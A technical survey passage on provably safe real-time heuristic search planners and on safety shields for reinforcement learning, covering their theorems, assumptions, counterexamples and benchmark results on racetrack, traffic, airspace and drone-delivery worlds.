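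On such a short road, eight expansions would have kept LSS-LRTA\* safe too. The benefit of a safety proof is clearer at higher speeds. For the car at speed 10 with 45 free cells ahead, a search guided by d_safe finds a proof in ten expansions, one for each unit of speed. With 44 free cells there is no proof, but confirming this would require expanding every state the car can still reach before the wall, more than a hundred in all. RTFS can skip this confirmation because it commits only to states with a proof.

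The example also leaves out an advantage the car would have in practice. If RTFS had driven it to cell 6, the planner would already have proved cell 6 at speed 3 safe. Both faster options from there are dead ends, so that proof must go through cell 8 at speed 2. The planner would have stored a label marking that option as safe, and a single expansion from cell 6 would have found it.

### What the planner remembers between rounds

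SafeRTS stores safety labels together with the learned h values so that later rounds can reuse them. The proof that justified the last move therefore serves as the backup for the next one. A stored label can also shorten a new proof, since the proof search can stop as soon as it reaches a labelled state.

RTFS also records dead ends. When SafeRTS expands every descendant of a state without finding a refuge, it treats the attempt as an ordinary failure and doesn't record that the state is a dead end. The state stays on the frontier with a low f, so the next stage of exploration may expand the same descendants again. RTFS prevents this with one flag per state. In Airspace, the flag would have saved only 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of expansions. Cserna and colleagues expect a larger benefit where an agent often returns to the same region, which can't happen in Airspace because the craft never visits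 a state twice.

A stored label remains valid only if its state includes everything the label depends on. In the traffic world, a cell may be safe at step 12 and fatal at step 13, so the planner has to label the cell and time together. Thomas, Ruml and Shimony (2024), in *Real-time Safe Interval Path Planning*, describe the same difficulty for learned costs, using the example of a delivery robot waiting at a red light at a pedestrian crossing. If the robot learns only that the crossing is closed at that exact moment, the knowledge is almost useless because it may have to check again a moment later. If it learns that the crossing is closed permanently, it may never reach its destination.

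They solve this by storing the cost as a function of departure time, which requires knowing in advance how the obstacles will move. They do this for costs but not for the safety labels of SafeRTS, where generalising too far would be more dangerous. A robot may walk into traffic if it wrongly remembers a crossing as safe, whereas mistaking an open crossing for a closed one leads to a detour.

### Working backwards from the fast path

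*Safe Temporal Planning for Urban Driving*, by Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, adapts the ideas behind SafeRTS to self-driving cars in a planner called SafeTLP. Because real traffic doesn't follow a known timetable, SafeTLP assumes that other road users may do something unexpected between rounds. It therefore discards the whole search graph after each round and stores no labels.

Cserna's dissertation describes SafeTLP, whose goal is for the car to be stationary at a point some distance ahead on the route. SafeTLP first searches for a fast path to that point, ignoring the speed at which the car would arrive. It then runs a proof search, which looks for a way to stop, from the last state on this path. If it finds none, it moves back to the previous state and tries again. Once an attempt succeeds, the plan is the fast path up to that state, followed by the stopping manoeuvre. If every attempt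 fails, SafeTLP searches from the car's present state for any path that ends in a stop. The proof searches share a list of expanded states, so none of them repeats another's work.

On the braking road, the fast path from rest leads through cells 1, 3 and 6 to cell 10, where the car arrives at speed 4. SafeTLP finds no way to stop from there. It then checks the previous state, cell 6 at speed 3, and finds that the car can brake through cells 8 and 9 to a halt at cell 10. The car therefore accelerates for three steps and then brakes. SafeTLP looks for the last state on one chosen path from which the car can still stop, whereas SafeRTS and RTFS-0 may prove frontier states safe on several branches.

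SafeTLP can also allow harder braking in the stopping manoeuvre than in normal driving. The car replans frequently and usually carries out only the first part of each plan, so passengers would rarely experience the final stop. In Cserna's tests, comfortable braking ranged from 0.8 to 1.5 metres per second squared, and the limit for the stopping manoeuvre ranged from 1.6 to 2.2. The stopping-distance formula gives the effect on speed: with 50 metres to spare, a car can stop from about 8.9 metres per second if it brakes at 0.8, and from about 12.6 if it brakes at 1.6. A planner that must always plan a comfortable stop has to keep to the lower speed, even if the car almost never makes that stop.

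## What has been proved about safety-marking planners

A conservative search commits to an action marked safe whenever it has one, so it can leave the safe states only in a round that ends with nothing marked. Cserna and colleagues began their 2018 analysis with a condition that rules out such rounds. The agent remains in safe states if it starts in one and the lookahead from every safe state reaches another.

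Suppose the agent leaves the safe states. A conservative search allows this only when no available action is marked. But the lookahead generated a safe state through a sequence of possible actions, so the planner must have marked the first action in that sequence, which is a contradiction.

### A refuge within reach

The theorem's condition is demanding because each safe state must lead to another until the agent reaches a goal. An agent that meets this condition never crashes in the model, but it may never reach a goal. For example, if the predicate accepts every stationary car, a car parked at a dead end meets the condition forever by staying there.

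Stored labels make the condition much easier to meet. While a car follows a safety proof from an earlier round, the planner can find the next safe state with a single expansion. It needs a new safe option only at the refuge where the proof ends, and there the car can stay put.

Simple safe search does not need stored labels if every safe state has a safe descendant at most k steps away and the budget allows a complete breadth-first search to depth k. On the racetrack, the depth limit restricts the car's speed. A car that reaches speed k on its next move needs k further steps to stop, but the breadth-first search extends only k − 1 steps beyond that move. The search therefore cannot prove a speed above k − 1 safe, which is a limit of 9 with the published setting of k = 10.

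The search budget in the 2018 tests was also too small for the theorem to cover fast cars. On open ground, a racetrack car can be in 249,001 different states after nine steps, and a complete search to depth ten has to expand them all. The tests allowed roughly 100 to 10,000 expansions per action. Slow cars need far fewer, because the search ends at the first refuge it generates.

Cserna and co-workers also proved that simple safe search is complete, under assumptions they call severe. A goal must be reachable from every state, and the search must always be able to prove the most attractive action safe. The first assumption rules out dead ends, so the result shows only that the safety check does not stop the search from reaching a goal in problems that LSS-LRTA\* could already solve.

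### The six assumptions behind SafeRTS

The theorem for SafeRTS is stronger, since it allows dead ends and still promises that the agent will reach a goal. It covers the best-safe commitment rule in a strict form, in which the planner may commit only to an explicitly safe state. The proof uses six assumptions:

| | Assumption | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | The number of states is finite | The search cannot go on for ever without finding a refuge, and an agent that never arrives must revisit states |
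| A1 | h is admissible and consistent | The h values have a ceiling, and A\* expands states in a predictable order |
| A2 | Every action costs at least some fixed positive amount | Going round a loop always costs something |
| A3 | The start and the goals are safe | The agent begins at a refuge, and a goal counts as a refuge it may move to |
| A4 | A goal is reachable from every safe state | No refuge is a dead end |
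| A5 | Every safe state has an identity action | The agent can wait at a refuge while the planner searches further |

An admissible h never overestimates the true cost. A consistent h never falls by more than the cost of the step taken:

h(s) ≤ c(s, s′) + h(s′)

where c(s, s′) is the cost of going from s to s′.

In the safety half of the argument, the agent moves from one refuge to the next. If A\* expands another refuge during the round, the agent goes there. Otherwise the agent waits, and the planner continues the same search tree in the next round. A\* must eventually expand a refuge because there are finitely many states and a goal, which counts as a refuge, is reachable.

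This can take a long time. If the predicate accepts only the start and the goal, SafeRTS waits at the start until it has found a complete route, as offline A\* does. The theorem guarantees that each round ends on time with a safe action, but that action may be to wait.

A3 also requires a small change to the racetrack predicate. The predicate accepts only stationary cars, but a car can cross the finish at speed, so the user has to make the predicate accept goal states as well.

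### Why the agent cannot circle for ever

An agent that always moves to a refuge could still go back and forth between two of them forever. The completeness proof rules this out because every loop raises at least one h value, and h values cannot rise without limit.

Suppose the agent moves from refuge a to refuge b. A\* has already expanded b, so f(b) is no higher than the lowest f on the frontier. The learning step assigns exactly that frontier value to a:

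new h(a) = lowest f on the frontier ≥ f(b) = c(a, b) + h(b)

If the old h(a) was less than c(a, b) + h(b), it rises. For a loop to leave every value unchanged, each h would have to equal the cost of the next move plus the h of the next state. Adding these equations around the loop gives

h(s₁) = total cost of the loop + h(s₁)

which is impossible, because the loop has a positive cost.

In a simple example, two refuges, A and B, are one step apart, and moving in either direction costs 1. Both start with an h of 5, and the true cost from A to the goal is 20. The first move to B raises h(A) to at least 6. Moving back raises h(B) to at least 7, and moving to B again raises h(A) to at least 8. Because h(A) can never exceed 20, the agent can leave A for B at most eight times.

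In general, the increases also need a minimum size, since infinitely many tiny increases could stay below the ceiling. Each learned value is an original h plus the action costs along a path without repetitions. A finite problem allows only finitely many such sums, so there is a smallest gap between different sums. Endless circling would therefore eventually push some h above the true cost, contradicting A1.

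A4 also matters most here. The true cost from a refuge is finite, which limits how far h can rise. The argument fails for dead ends because h has no such limit there.

*Windowed MAPF with Completeness Guarantees* (2024) adapts the same learning mechanism to problems in which several agents must find paths without blocking one another. For single agents, the general proofs by Wild Thomas and Ruml also rely on rising h values, and their 2025 version does not require h to be admissible or consistent. Any overestimates within the set of states where the agent is circulating fall first, layer by layer from the edge of the set, and the lowest values then rise until the agent leaves. But that proof assumes that there are no dead ends and that the planner always heads for a lower h, whereas a SafeRTS agent may have to take a refuge in a less promising direction.

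Consistency can matter even when h never overestimates. In Wild Thomas and Ruml's six-cell example, where LRTA\* moves back and forth forever, two adjacent cells have h values of 3 and 1. The heuristic is inconsistent because the estimate falls by 2 for a step that costs 1. With a consistent heuristic, LRTA\* is complete in a world without dead ends.

### A fork that no planner can always get right

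Cserna and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep the agent safe in every problem or be complete in every problem, so a proof of either property has to assume something about the problem.

The construction is a one-way path that forks at a state n, with the only goal on one branch and a dead end on the other. The planner can expand k states before it has to choose a branch. The first k + 1 states on each branch are indistinguishable from those on the other, with identical h and d_safe values, so the planner has to break a tie. The goal is on whichever branch the planner does not pick, so the agent reaches the dead end.

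An aircraft in cloud faces much the same problem if it has to enter one of two narrow valleys and one is closed at the far end. A faster computer doesn't solve the problem, because the identical stretches can be longer. Starting the search before the agent reaches the fork doesn't help either, because a finite approach gives the planner only a finite number of extra expansions. A planner that chooses by coin toss has an even chance at one fork, but it gets through ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

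The fork depends on two features that a real problem may lack. First, the agent has no refuge where it can wait, so SafeRTS cannot extend its search over several rounds as it would under A5. Second, neither the heuristics nor the predicate gives any information about the branches. If the user could write a predicate that recognised a refuge near the start of the good branch, the planner would find that refuge in time.

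Even with a complete map and no deadline, a planner may need an impractical amount of time to identify dead ends. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) points out that this problem is NP-complete in many environments, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in all cases.

### What the proofs cost

The theorems that Cserna and colleagues published in 2019 are about effort. They formalise the case for exploring first and attempting safety proofs afterwards.

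The theorem concerns a search tree after i expansions and the larger tree that the same search has built after j. It states that finding the shortest path to a refuge from every state in the smaller tree that can reach one takes no more expansions when starting from the larger tree than from the smaller one.

Only the part of a path beyond the frontier still has to be searched. To show that this part never grows, Cserna and co-workers add states to the tree one at a time. If the new state is a refuge, any proof that ends there is complete. If it lies on a shortest proof, less of that proof remains to be found. Otherwise, the part left to search stays the same.

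This argument is based on the number of steps on the shortest path, but a planner's work depends on how many states it expands to find that path. In the Airspace world, the two numbers are close near the ground and further apart higher up. The average proof was 4 steps long and took 4 expansions at altitude 3, compared with 32 steps and 68 expansions at altitude 19.

The theorem is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that the new approach provably performs at least as well as SafeRTS. It compares the effort needed to obtain a set of labels, not how soon the agent reaches the goal. On one racetrack, SafeRTS reached the goal sooner at low and medium budgets. The paper contains no completeness theorem for RTFS. The SafeRTS proof does not apply directly, because the published RTFS algorithm ends the run when it finds no safe target, even if the agent could wait.

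Cserna proves two further results for SafeTLP, the driving planner. First, SafeTLP finds a safe plan whenever the model contains one, because as a last resort it searches every reachable state. Second, in the worst case, it expands at most twice as many states as a planner that searches only for paths ending in a stop. This bound allows each state one expansion during the safety proofs and one during the last-resort search, but it omits SafeTLP's initial search for a fast path, so a bound of three times is more reliable. Neither result guarantees that the search finishes before the deadline.

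### The planner in the proof and the planner in the tests

The SafeRTS theorem requires best-safe, but the published experiments used safe-toward-best. The difference is large on the racetrack, where best-safe requires every commitment to end with the car at rest. Safe-toward-best allows a commitment to end while the car is still moving, provided the planner has found a way to stop it.

With that rule, two steps in the completeness proof fail. First, a moving car has no identity action, so it cannot wait for the planner to search further. Second, the planner may commit to a frontier state that A\* has not expanded. Suppose the best frontier state has an f of 11 but no safety proof, so the planner commits to another with an f of 12. Learning sets the current state's h to 11. If it was already 11, the agent has moved without raising any h value, and the argument about loops no longer applies.

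The tested planner may not get stuck, but the proof doesn't rule it out. The safety guarantee is less affected, because a car with a stored proof always has a marked next step under either rule.

In the traffic world, A5 fails even at a refuge, because the obstacles keep moving while the agent waits. The search tree from the previous round starts one time step too early, and a gap it found in the traffic may have closed. The planner has to search again from the new state, so the proof can no longer rely on the tree growing during the wait until it contains a refuge. Staying in the bunker still satisfies the first theorem, so an agent that starts in a bunker can remain safe indefinitely, but it has no guarantee of getting across. Some of the traffic tests also began outside a bunker, contrary to A3.

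### When a refuge is more than a place to stop

A4 effectively requires a strong predicate, one that accepts a state only if a goal is reachable from it. The planner never checks whether the user's predicate meets this requirement.

The user can sometimes confirm that a predicate is strong. A racetrack car at rest can move one cell and stop again, so it can crawl along any unobstructed route. "Stationary" is therefore a strong predicate on any map where every cell the car can occupy has an unobstructed route to a goal. An ordinary search of the map, ignoring speed, can check this before the race. In Airspace, there are no obstacles at altitude 1, so a craft at altitude 0 or 1 can always reach the finish.

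The bunker predicate is not strong, because obstacles may block every route out. The "stationary" predicate is not strong either if the car cannot reverse and the map contains a dead end. The planner may then drive into the dead end with a valid safety proof at every step.

### Three meanings of "provably safe"

To call such a planner "provably safe" can mean any of the following:

- the model contains a path from the present state to a state that the predicate accepts;
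- the states that the predicate accepts really are safe in the model;
- the model matches the world.

The planner itself establishes, by search, that a path to safety exists. For example, if SafeTLP has 50 metres to spare and may brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, it can find a stopping manoeuvre from 12.6 metres per second. Anyone can check the result by following the path through the model step by step.

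The user must define in advance the predicate that determines whether the end of a path is safe. Cserna treats a stationary car as safe in city traffic but notes that on a highway the safe state might be a car pulled over at the side of the road. Under the city predicate, a plan that stops the car in a highway lane would count as safe. The user must also specify which sense of safety is meant. For avoiding collisions, the user must show that the car can stay where it stops without being hit, while for completeness a goal must also be reachable from there.

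A theorem about search cannot show that the model matches the world. The 2018 proofs assume that the planner knows the full state, that time passes in discrete steps and that each action has exactly one outcome. They also assume that the computer completes the expansions on time, and the experiments counted expansions instead of seconds. SafeTLP replans every round, but each plan still relies on a prediction of what other road users will do next.

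One wrong number in the model can make a plan unsafe despite its safety proof. If ice reduces the available braking from 1.6 to 1.2 metres per second squared, the car in the example is still travelling at about 6 metres per second, or 22 kilometres per hour, at the end of its 50 metres. The proof remains correct in the model, and further search would not reveal the mistake because every search would use the same braking figure.

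## What has been proved about shields

The planners described so far prove states safe one at a time, during operation. A shield blocks or replaces a decision-maker's unsafe actions. It relies on a calculation over a whole model, usually completed before the system starts.

Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 as attachments that enforce safety rules on a running system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Such a program especially needs a shield because it has to try actions before it knows what they do.

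### A shield for an icy road

To build a shield, the user first models the environment, covering at least what matters for safety. A computer then finds the states from which the system can avoid harm forever. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in those states.

The five-state model below describes a car on an icy road. Where an action has two possible outcomes, the result depends on the ice.

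| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | Stay | Parked |
| Parked | Pull away | Slow |
| Slow | Brake | Parked |
| Slow | Hold speed | Slow |
| Slow | Accelerate | Fast |
| Fast | Brake | Slow or skidding |
| Fast | Hold speed | Fast or skidding |
| Skidding | Brake | Crashed |
| Skidding | Steer | Slow or crashed |
| Crashed | None | None |

The calculation starts with every state except "crashed" and repeatedly removes states in which every action might lead outside the remaining set. It removes "skidding" first, because braking and steering can both end in a crash. It removes "fast" next, because both of its actions can lead to a state already removed. It keeps "slow", because braking always brings the car to "parked". Another pass removes nothing, so the calculation ends with "parked" and "slow".

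Alshiekh and colleagues call this final set the winning region, because they treat the problem as a game between the system and its environment. It contains exactly the states with V = 0 in Schmalz and Jain's formula. When the car is slow, the shield lets it brake or hold its speed but not accelerate, even though the car would still be two steps from a crash once it was going fast.

The paper's example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to two litres flow in per second while the valve is open, up to one litre flows out, and the valve must stay in each new position for three seconds. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield won't open the valve if the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres and the level must stay below 100. The learner's task is to save heating energy, but the safety model leaves out the heater.

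### Why one local rule is enough

A classical shield, one that must rule out harm completely, has two guarantees. It is safe, meaning the shielded system never comes to harm in the model, whatever the decision-maker tries to do. It is also maximally permissive, meaning it never interferes with a decision-maker that would have been safe on its own.

The calculation removes every state that has no action certain to keep the system in the winning region. A system that starts in the region therefore always has an allowed action, and no allowed action takes it out, so it stays safe.

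To prove permissiveness, suppose that the shield blocks an action. The action could lead to a state outside the region, from which some series of outcomes ends in harm whatever the system does next. A decision-maker that takes the action was therefore unsafe without the shield.

Neither argument depends on how the system reached its current state. The shield rules out any action with even one possible path to harm, so it doesn't need a record of earlier steps or information about later plans.

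Both guarantees depend on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues show that every blocked action would be dangerous in some environment that fits the model. The real environment may be safer, so on a dry road the car's shield would block acceleration unnecessarily. The shield can also allow dangerous actions, which is more serious. If its observations contradict the model, for example because the tank fills faster than it should, the construction counts the game as won and the shield allows every action from then on.

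### A list of actions or a correction

A pre-shield gives the decision-maker a list of allowed actions before it chooses. For the slow car, the list contains "brake" and "hold speed". A post-shield lets the decision-maker choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe, so it would replace "accelerate" with "brake" or "hold speed". *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) defines permissiveness separately for each. A permissive pre-shield must list every safe action, and a permissive post-shield may intervene only when safety would otherwise be at risk.

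A pre-shield works only with a decision-maker that can restrict its choices to a list, while a post-shield also works with a finished program that has no information about the shield. To keep corrections close to the program's original choice, Alshiekh and colleagues let it submit a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

A program trained with a shield may not be safe without one, so the shield has to stay on after training. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shields improved performance during training in every case. But in most experiments, policies learned with a shield were less safe when run without it than policies learned with no shield, even when the learner received a negative reward for each blocked action.

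*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) uses "shielding" for a different method, which changes the available actions beforehand so that no plan can reach a given bad state.

### When some risk is acceptable

A classical shield blocks any action that might lead to unavoidable danger, however unlikely that is. In a simulated corridor with slippery cells and a pit, such a shield allowed only 2 per cent of the actions of an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety. Users may therefore prefer to limit the probability of harm over a whole run, for example to 0.2.

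Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that the two guarantees are then incompatible. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which each action leads to its possible next states with fixed probabilities. Their counterexample has five states and a limit of 0.5 on the probability of harm. From the start, the system moves to state A or state B with equal probability. In either state, it can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to cause harm, and then the run ends.

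| Choice at A | Choice at B | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 0 | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmless | 0.5 | Yes |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0.5 | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmful | 1 | No |

A safe shield has to change the policy in the last row. If it blocks the harmful action at A, it also blocks that action for the safe policy in the second row, because the two policies behave identically up to that point. If it blocks the harmful action at B instead, it interferes with the safe policy in the third row. Any safe shield therefore interferes with at least one safe policy.

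Heck and colleagues extend the result to every limit strictly between 0 and 1. More computing power would not help, because the shield already has the complete model. The planner in the search theorem about the fork, by contrast, ran out of time to explore the two branches. The shield lacks information about what the decision-maker would have done in the branch the system didn't enter. It needs this information because the limit applies to all possible runs together, and a shield observes only one.

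### How small risks add up

One common type, the δ-shield, keeps the simplicity of a local rule. Jansen, Könighofer and others proposed it in 2020. It defines the risk of an action as the probability of later harm if every choice after that action is as safe as possible, and it allows an action if

δ × risk of the action ≤ lowest risk available in the state

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest alternative.

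This rule doesn't limit the total risk. In an example by Heck and colleagues, a system meets two optional gambles and then a final danger that it can't avoid, each with a 10 per cent chance of harm. At either gamble, the lowest available risk is 0.1, because the system can decline. The risk of accepting is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

A shield with δ = 0.5 allows both gambles, because half of 0.19 is less than 0.1. A system that accepts both comes to harm with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which exceeds a limit of 0.2. Accepting only one would keep it within the limit, so the right decision at the second gamble depends on whether the system accepted the first. With ten such gambles in a row, the same shield would let the probability of harm rise to 0.69.

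The rule can also be too strict. If the safest action carries no risk, the right-hand side is zero and the shield blocks every action with any risk at all. Heck and colleagues found that this made the δ-shield behave exactly like a classical shield on all their benchmarks. A variant that permits a fixed increase in risk was often too lenient. In a simulated power-management task, it blocked none of the actions chosen by an agent that ignored safety, so the probability of harm stayed at 0.479 even when the limit was 0.01.

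### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

The alternatives that Heck and colleagues propose use the history of the run. Their optimistic shield assumes that in every branch the system didn't enter, it would have acted as safely as possible. It adds up the extra risk taken along the actual path:

incurred risk = sum over steps of [ probability of reaching the step × (risk of the choice − lowest risk available) ]

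The shield allows a choice if this sum is at most the limit minus the lowest risk at the start. In the model with states A and B, the lowest risk at the start is 0, so the allowance is 0.5. The harmful action at A uses 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, so the shield allows it. The same calculation allows the harmful action at B, so a system that always chooses the harmful action passes every check.

The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in the other branches and allows a risky choice only after the system has acted safely enough to make up for that assumption. In the same model, it blocks the harmful action in both places.

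The optimistic shield is maximally permissive, but its safety guarantee is weak. It ensures only that the choices made in any single run could have come from some safe policy. The pessimistic shield is safe but only weakly permissive, meaning that it intervenes only if the choices could have come from an unsafe policy.

A saturated shield lies between the two. It is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy. In the model with A and B, one saturated shield allows the harmful action only at A, and another allows it only at B. A third allows it with probability up to 0.3 at A and up to 0.7 at B. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield, but they have no general algorithm for computing one.

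The program builds towards a saturated shield step by step, using a log of the decision-maker's past choices. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through the log and tries to add each choice. It keeps the addition if even the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield would allow stays within the limit. The order of the log matters, because adding the harmful action at A leaves no allowance for B.

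The program can also collect the log during operation, but it must change the shield only after a run ends. If it updated the shield during a run, it would accept the harmful action at A in runs that reach A, and at B in runs that reach B, so the probability of harm would be 1 even though every update would look safe.

The table shows how the agent that ignored safety performed in two simulated drone-delivery tasks, both with a limit of 0.2. The smaller model has 1,859 states and the larger about 87,000.

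| Shield | Harm, smaller task | Actions allowed | Harm, larger task | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% | 0.912 | 100% |
| Classical | 0 | 21% | 0 | 16% |
| δ-shield, fixed increase | 0.240 | 100% | 0.139 | 92% |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | 100% | 0.586 | 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 21% | 0 | 16% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 66% | 0.200 | 74% |
| Built during operation | 0.160 | 54% | 0.197 | 73% |

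The pessimistic shield allowed no more actions than the classical one, so its theoretical advantage had no practical value in these tasks. The δ-shield did best on the larger task but had no effect on the smaller one, and its rule guarantees neither result. The two constructed shields met the limit in both tasks and allowed several times as many actions as the classical shield.

The more complex shields need more data and memory than the simpler ones. The log contained a million steps, but 40,000 were nearly enough in most tests. The slowest shield still handled about 700 decisions per second on one processor core.

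### Declaring a risk budget

The impossibility theorem applies to shields that receive only the history and the current choice. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) obtains both guarantees by requiring the decision-maker to also declare, with each action, how much risk to reserve for each possible next state. The shield accepts the declaration if the expected total doesn't exceed the current budget.

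In the model with A and B, the system starts with a budget of 0.5. It can declare that it reserves 1 for A and 0 for B, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The shield will then allow the harmful action at A but not at B. The system can also reserve 0 for A and 1 for B, but it can't reserve 1 for both. The declaration gives the shield the missing information about the other branch, so it can distinguish the acceptable policies from the unacceptable one. Under mild assumptions, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. However, the shield no longer works with every program, only with those that can make such declarations.

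Their method also handles probabilities that the user estimates from data. It replaces each estimate with a range that contains the true value with high confidence and checks declarations against the worst values in the range. If the probability of reaching A lies between 0.4 and 0.6, reserving 1 for A could use 0.6, which is over budget. Reserving 0.8 would use at most 0.48. More data narrows the ranges, so the shield becomes less restrictive without losing its guarantee. In their experiments, an existing method that used single estimates sometimes broke the safety limit.

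### Shields that look ahead during operation

The shields above require solving the whole model in advance. That model grows exponentially with the number of moving objects. On a grid of 100 cells, one robot has 100 possible positions, and four robots have 100 million possible combinations.

Könighofer and colleagues therefore calculate their shield during operation and consider only the next k steps. In their example, a service robot in a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the end. The shield uses that time to calculate the collision risk of each direction the robot could take next, allowing for everything the other robots might do in the meantime. It then applies the δ rule. The safest direction always passes, so the robot always has at least one permitted direction.

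The horizon also has to be finite because, if some risk remains at every step, the probability of harm over unlimited time is often 1 for every action, so actions can't be compared by it. But a shield with a short horizon can miss a danger just beyond it. For the doomed car at speed 10 with 44 free cells, a shield with k = 8 would rate full braking as free of risk. SafeRTS would not accept this state, because no path leads from it to a refuge. Model predictive shielding likewise requires a backup policy that can reach a permanently safe state within the horizon.

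Könighofer and colleagues give no upper bound on the calculation time, so the system must be able to wait if the shield isn't ready. They recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points, and they expect the method to fail if every state requires a decision, as on the racetrack.

### Shielding software in 2026

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that connects shields to standard learning software. Until recently, users had to write this connection themselves. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk threshold, and chooses a pre-shield or a post-shield. A post-shield also needs a replacement rule, such as always braking or taking the safe action that the learner rates highest. If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield offers the least risky ones, so the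 system can still act but may exceed the threshold.

TempestPy applies the threshold to each action separately, which leaves room for risks to add up. If a system can repeat an action with a 1 per cent chance of harm a hundred times, the total probability is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

although every single step meets a threshold of 0.01. A threshold of zero avoids this problem, because the shield is then a classical one.

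Pranger and Könighofer tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on a slippery path beside lava. The shielded agents fell in only a few times during training, but an unshielded agent kept falling in even after it had learned to collect a reasonable reward. In another test, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent, with a threshold of zero and a model that assumed the worst possible opponent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one was caught more and more often.

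The library stores every state of the model individually, which limits it to small problems. Users also have to write the model themselves, except in MiniGridSafe, the accompanying collection of grid worlds, which generates it automatically.

### Shield or search

Whether a shield is practical depends more on how the number of states grows than on the number itself. Heck and colleagues calculated the lowest risks for their 87,000-state model in less than a second, so a shield for a racetrack of moderate size is realistic. A busy road is much harder because the model must cover the possible positions of all the vehicles. A change to the map may also require a new calculation.

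A search with a safety predicate avoids most of this work because it tries to prove safety only for the options it is considering. But if it runs out of expansions before it finds a proof, the planner may have to reject an option that a classical shield would allow immediately.

A classical shield has no "unknown" category, because the calculation has already placed every state in the model inside or outside the winning region. It doesn't need a list of refuges either. An aircraft that can circle indefinitely without hitting anything is in the winning region, even if it can't land. A search for a safety proof would find one for this aircraft only if the user had included the holding pattern in the predicate.

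A shield, like a predicate that isn't strong, doesn't ensure that the system reaches its goal. For example, the shield for the icy road allows the car to stay parked forever.

If a shield is available, a lookahead planner can use it inside the search to remove unsafe actions before comparing costs. A post-shield outside the search also prevents the crash on the braking road, by changing speed 4 at cell 6 to speed 2. But the planner will have used its expansions on a route the car can't take, and it has to search again from cell 8.

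## Benchmark experiments with safety-marking planners

In 2018, Cserna and colleagues tested their planners on the racetrack and in the traffic world. Only the racetrack has the properties their guarantees require.

The traffic tests used 100 random grids of 50 by 50 cells. Each cell had a 50 per cent chance of starting with an obstacle and a 10 per cent chance of being a bunker, so a typical grid held about 1,250 obstacles and 250 bunkers. Obstacles moved one cell per step in a straight line, turned back at edges and bunkers, and passed through one another. The agent had to get from the upper-left corner to the lower-right, which took at least 98 moves.

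The racetrack tests used three maps: a track from earlier research, that track combined with another, and a new map cluttered with obstacles. Each map had 25 random starting positions, all nearly as far from the goal as the map allowed.

Planners received a fixed number of expansions per action, from roughly 100 to 10,000. A run counted as a failure if the agent crashed or if the planner used more than ten minutes of processor time or 20 gigabytes of memory. The published success rates therefore don't separate crashes from runs that exceeded these limits.

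### Which planners failed

LSS-LRTA\* failed more often when it had less time, and even 1,000 expansions per action did not keep it safe in either world. The planner's model matched the simulated world exactly, so it crashed because it had not searched the right states before it moved, not because of a faulty sensor or a wrong prediction.

Simple safe search, which begins each round with a breadth-first search for a refuge, did far better but still failed a few runs at low budgets in both worlds. Cserna and colleagues link these failures to its caution, because an agent that can't find a refuge closer to the goal stays safe but doesn't reach it.

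The result for S0 is the most informative because S0 differs from SafeRTS only in lacking a deliberate search for refuges. It uses the same predicate, stores the same labels and chooses its target by the same rule. S0 did better than LSS-LRTA\* in both worlds and better than simple safe search on the racetrack, but it was not reliable. In traffic, where one cell in ten is a bunker, a search for the goal comes across refuges by chance, and S0 only occasionally missed the time limit. On the racetrack, a search that favours speed seldom finds any. A planner therefore has to use some of its expansions to look for safe states instead of relying on noticing them in passing.

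SafeRTS never failed in these experiments. The theory leads us to expect this on the racetrack. Traffic is a stronger test, because some runs began outside a bunker and a crash was possible from the first move. Even so, 100 successes on 100 random grids are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### What safety cost in 2018

To compare speed, Cserna and colleagues divided the time from the start of planning until the agent reached the goal by the time needed to carry out the best possible plan. An unsafe planner that reached the goal only on easy runs would look fast by this measure, so they left out a planner's results at any budget where it failed even once. That removed most of the results for LSS-LRTA\* in both worlds, and most of those for S0 and simple safe search on the racetrack. As a result, the 2018 data can't show how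 much time SafeRTS loses compared with a planner that ignores safety.

Among the remaining real-time planners, SafeRTS reached the goal soonest. In traffic, its time was close to that of A\*, but A\* would not work there in practice because the obstacles would move before it finished planning.

On the cluttered racetrack, SafeRTS also had a higher average speed than S0 and simple safe search. The car can go only as fast as the planner can prove safe, so a planner that is better at finding proofs allows higher speeds. All the planners reached higher speeds when they had more expansions.

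### A world where speed and danger rise together

Racetracks are an imperfect test of safe planning because luck in a single choice may determine the result. For example, a car may have to choose between two stretches of track that look identical as far as the planner can search, when one leads to a much longer route and the car can't switch later. Cserna and colleagues designed the Airspace world in 2019 so that no single decision matters so much.

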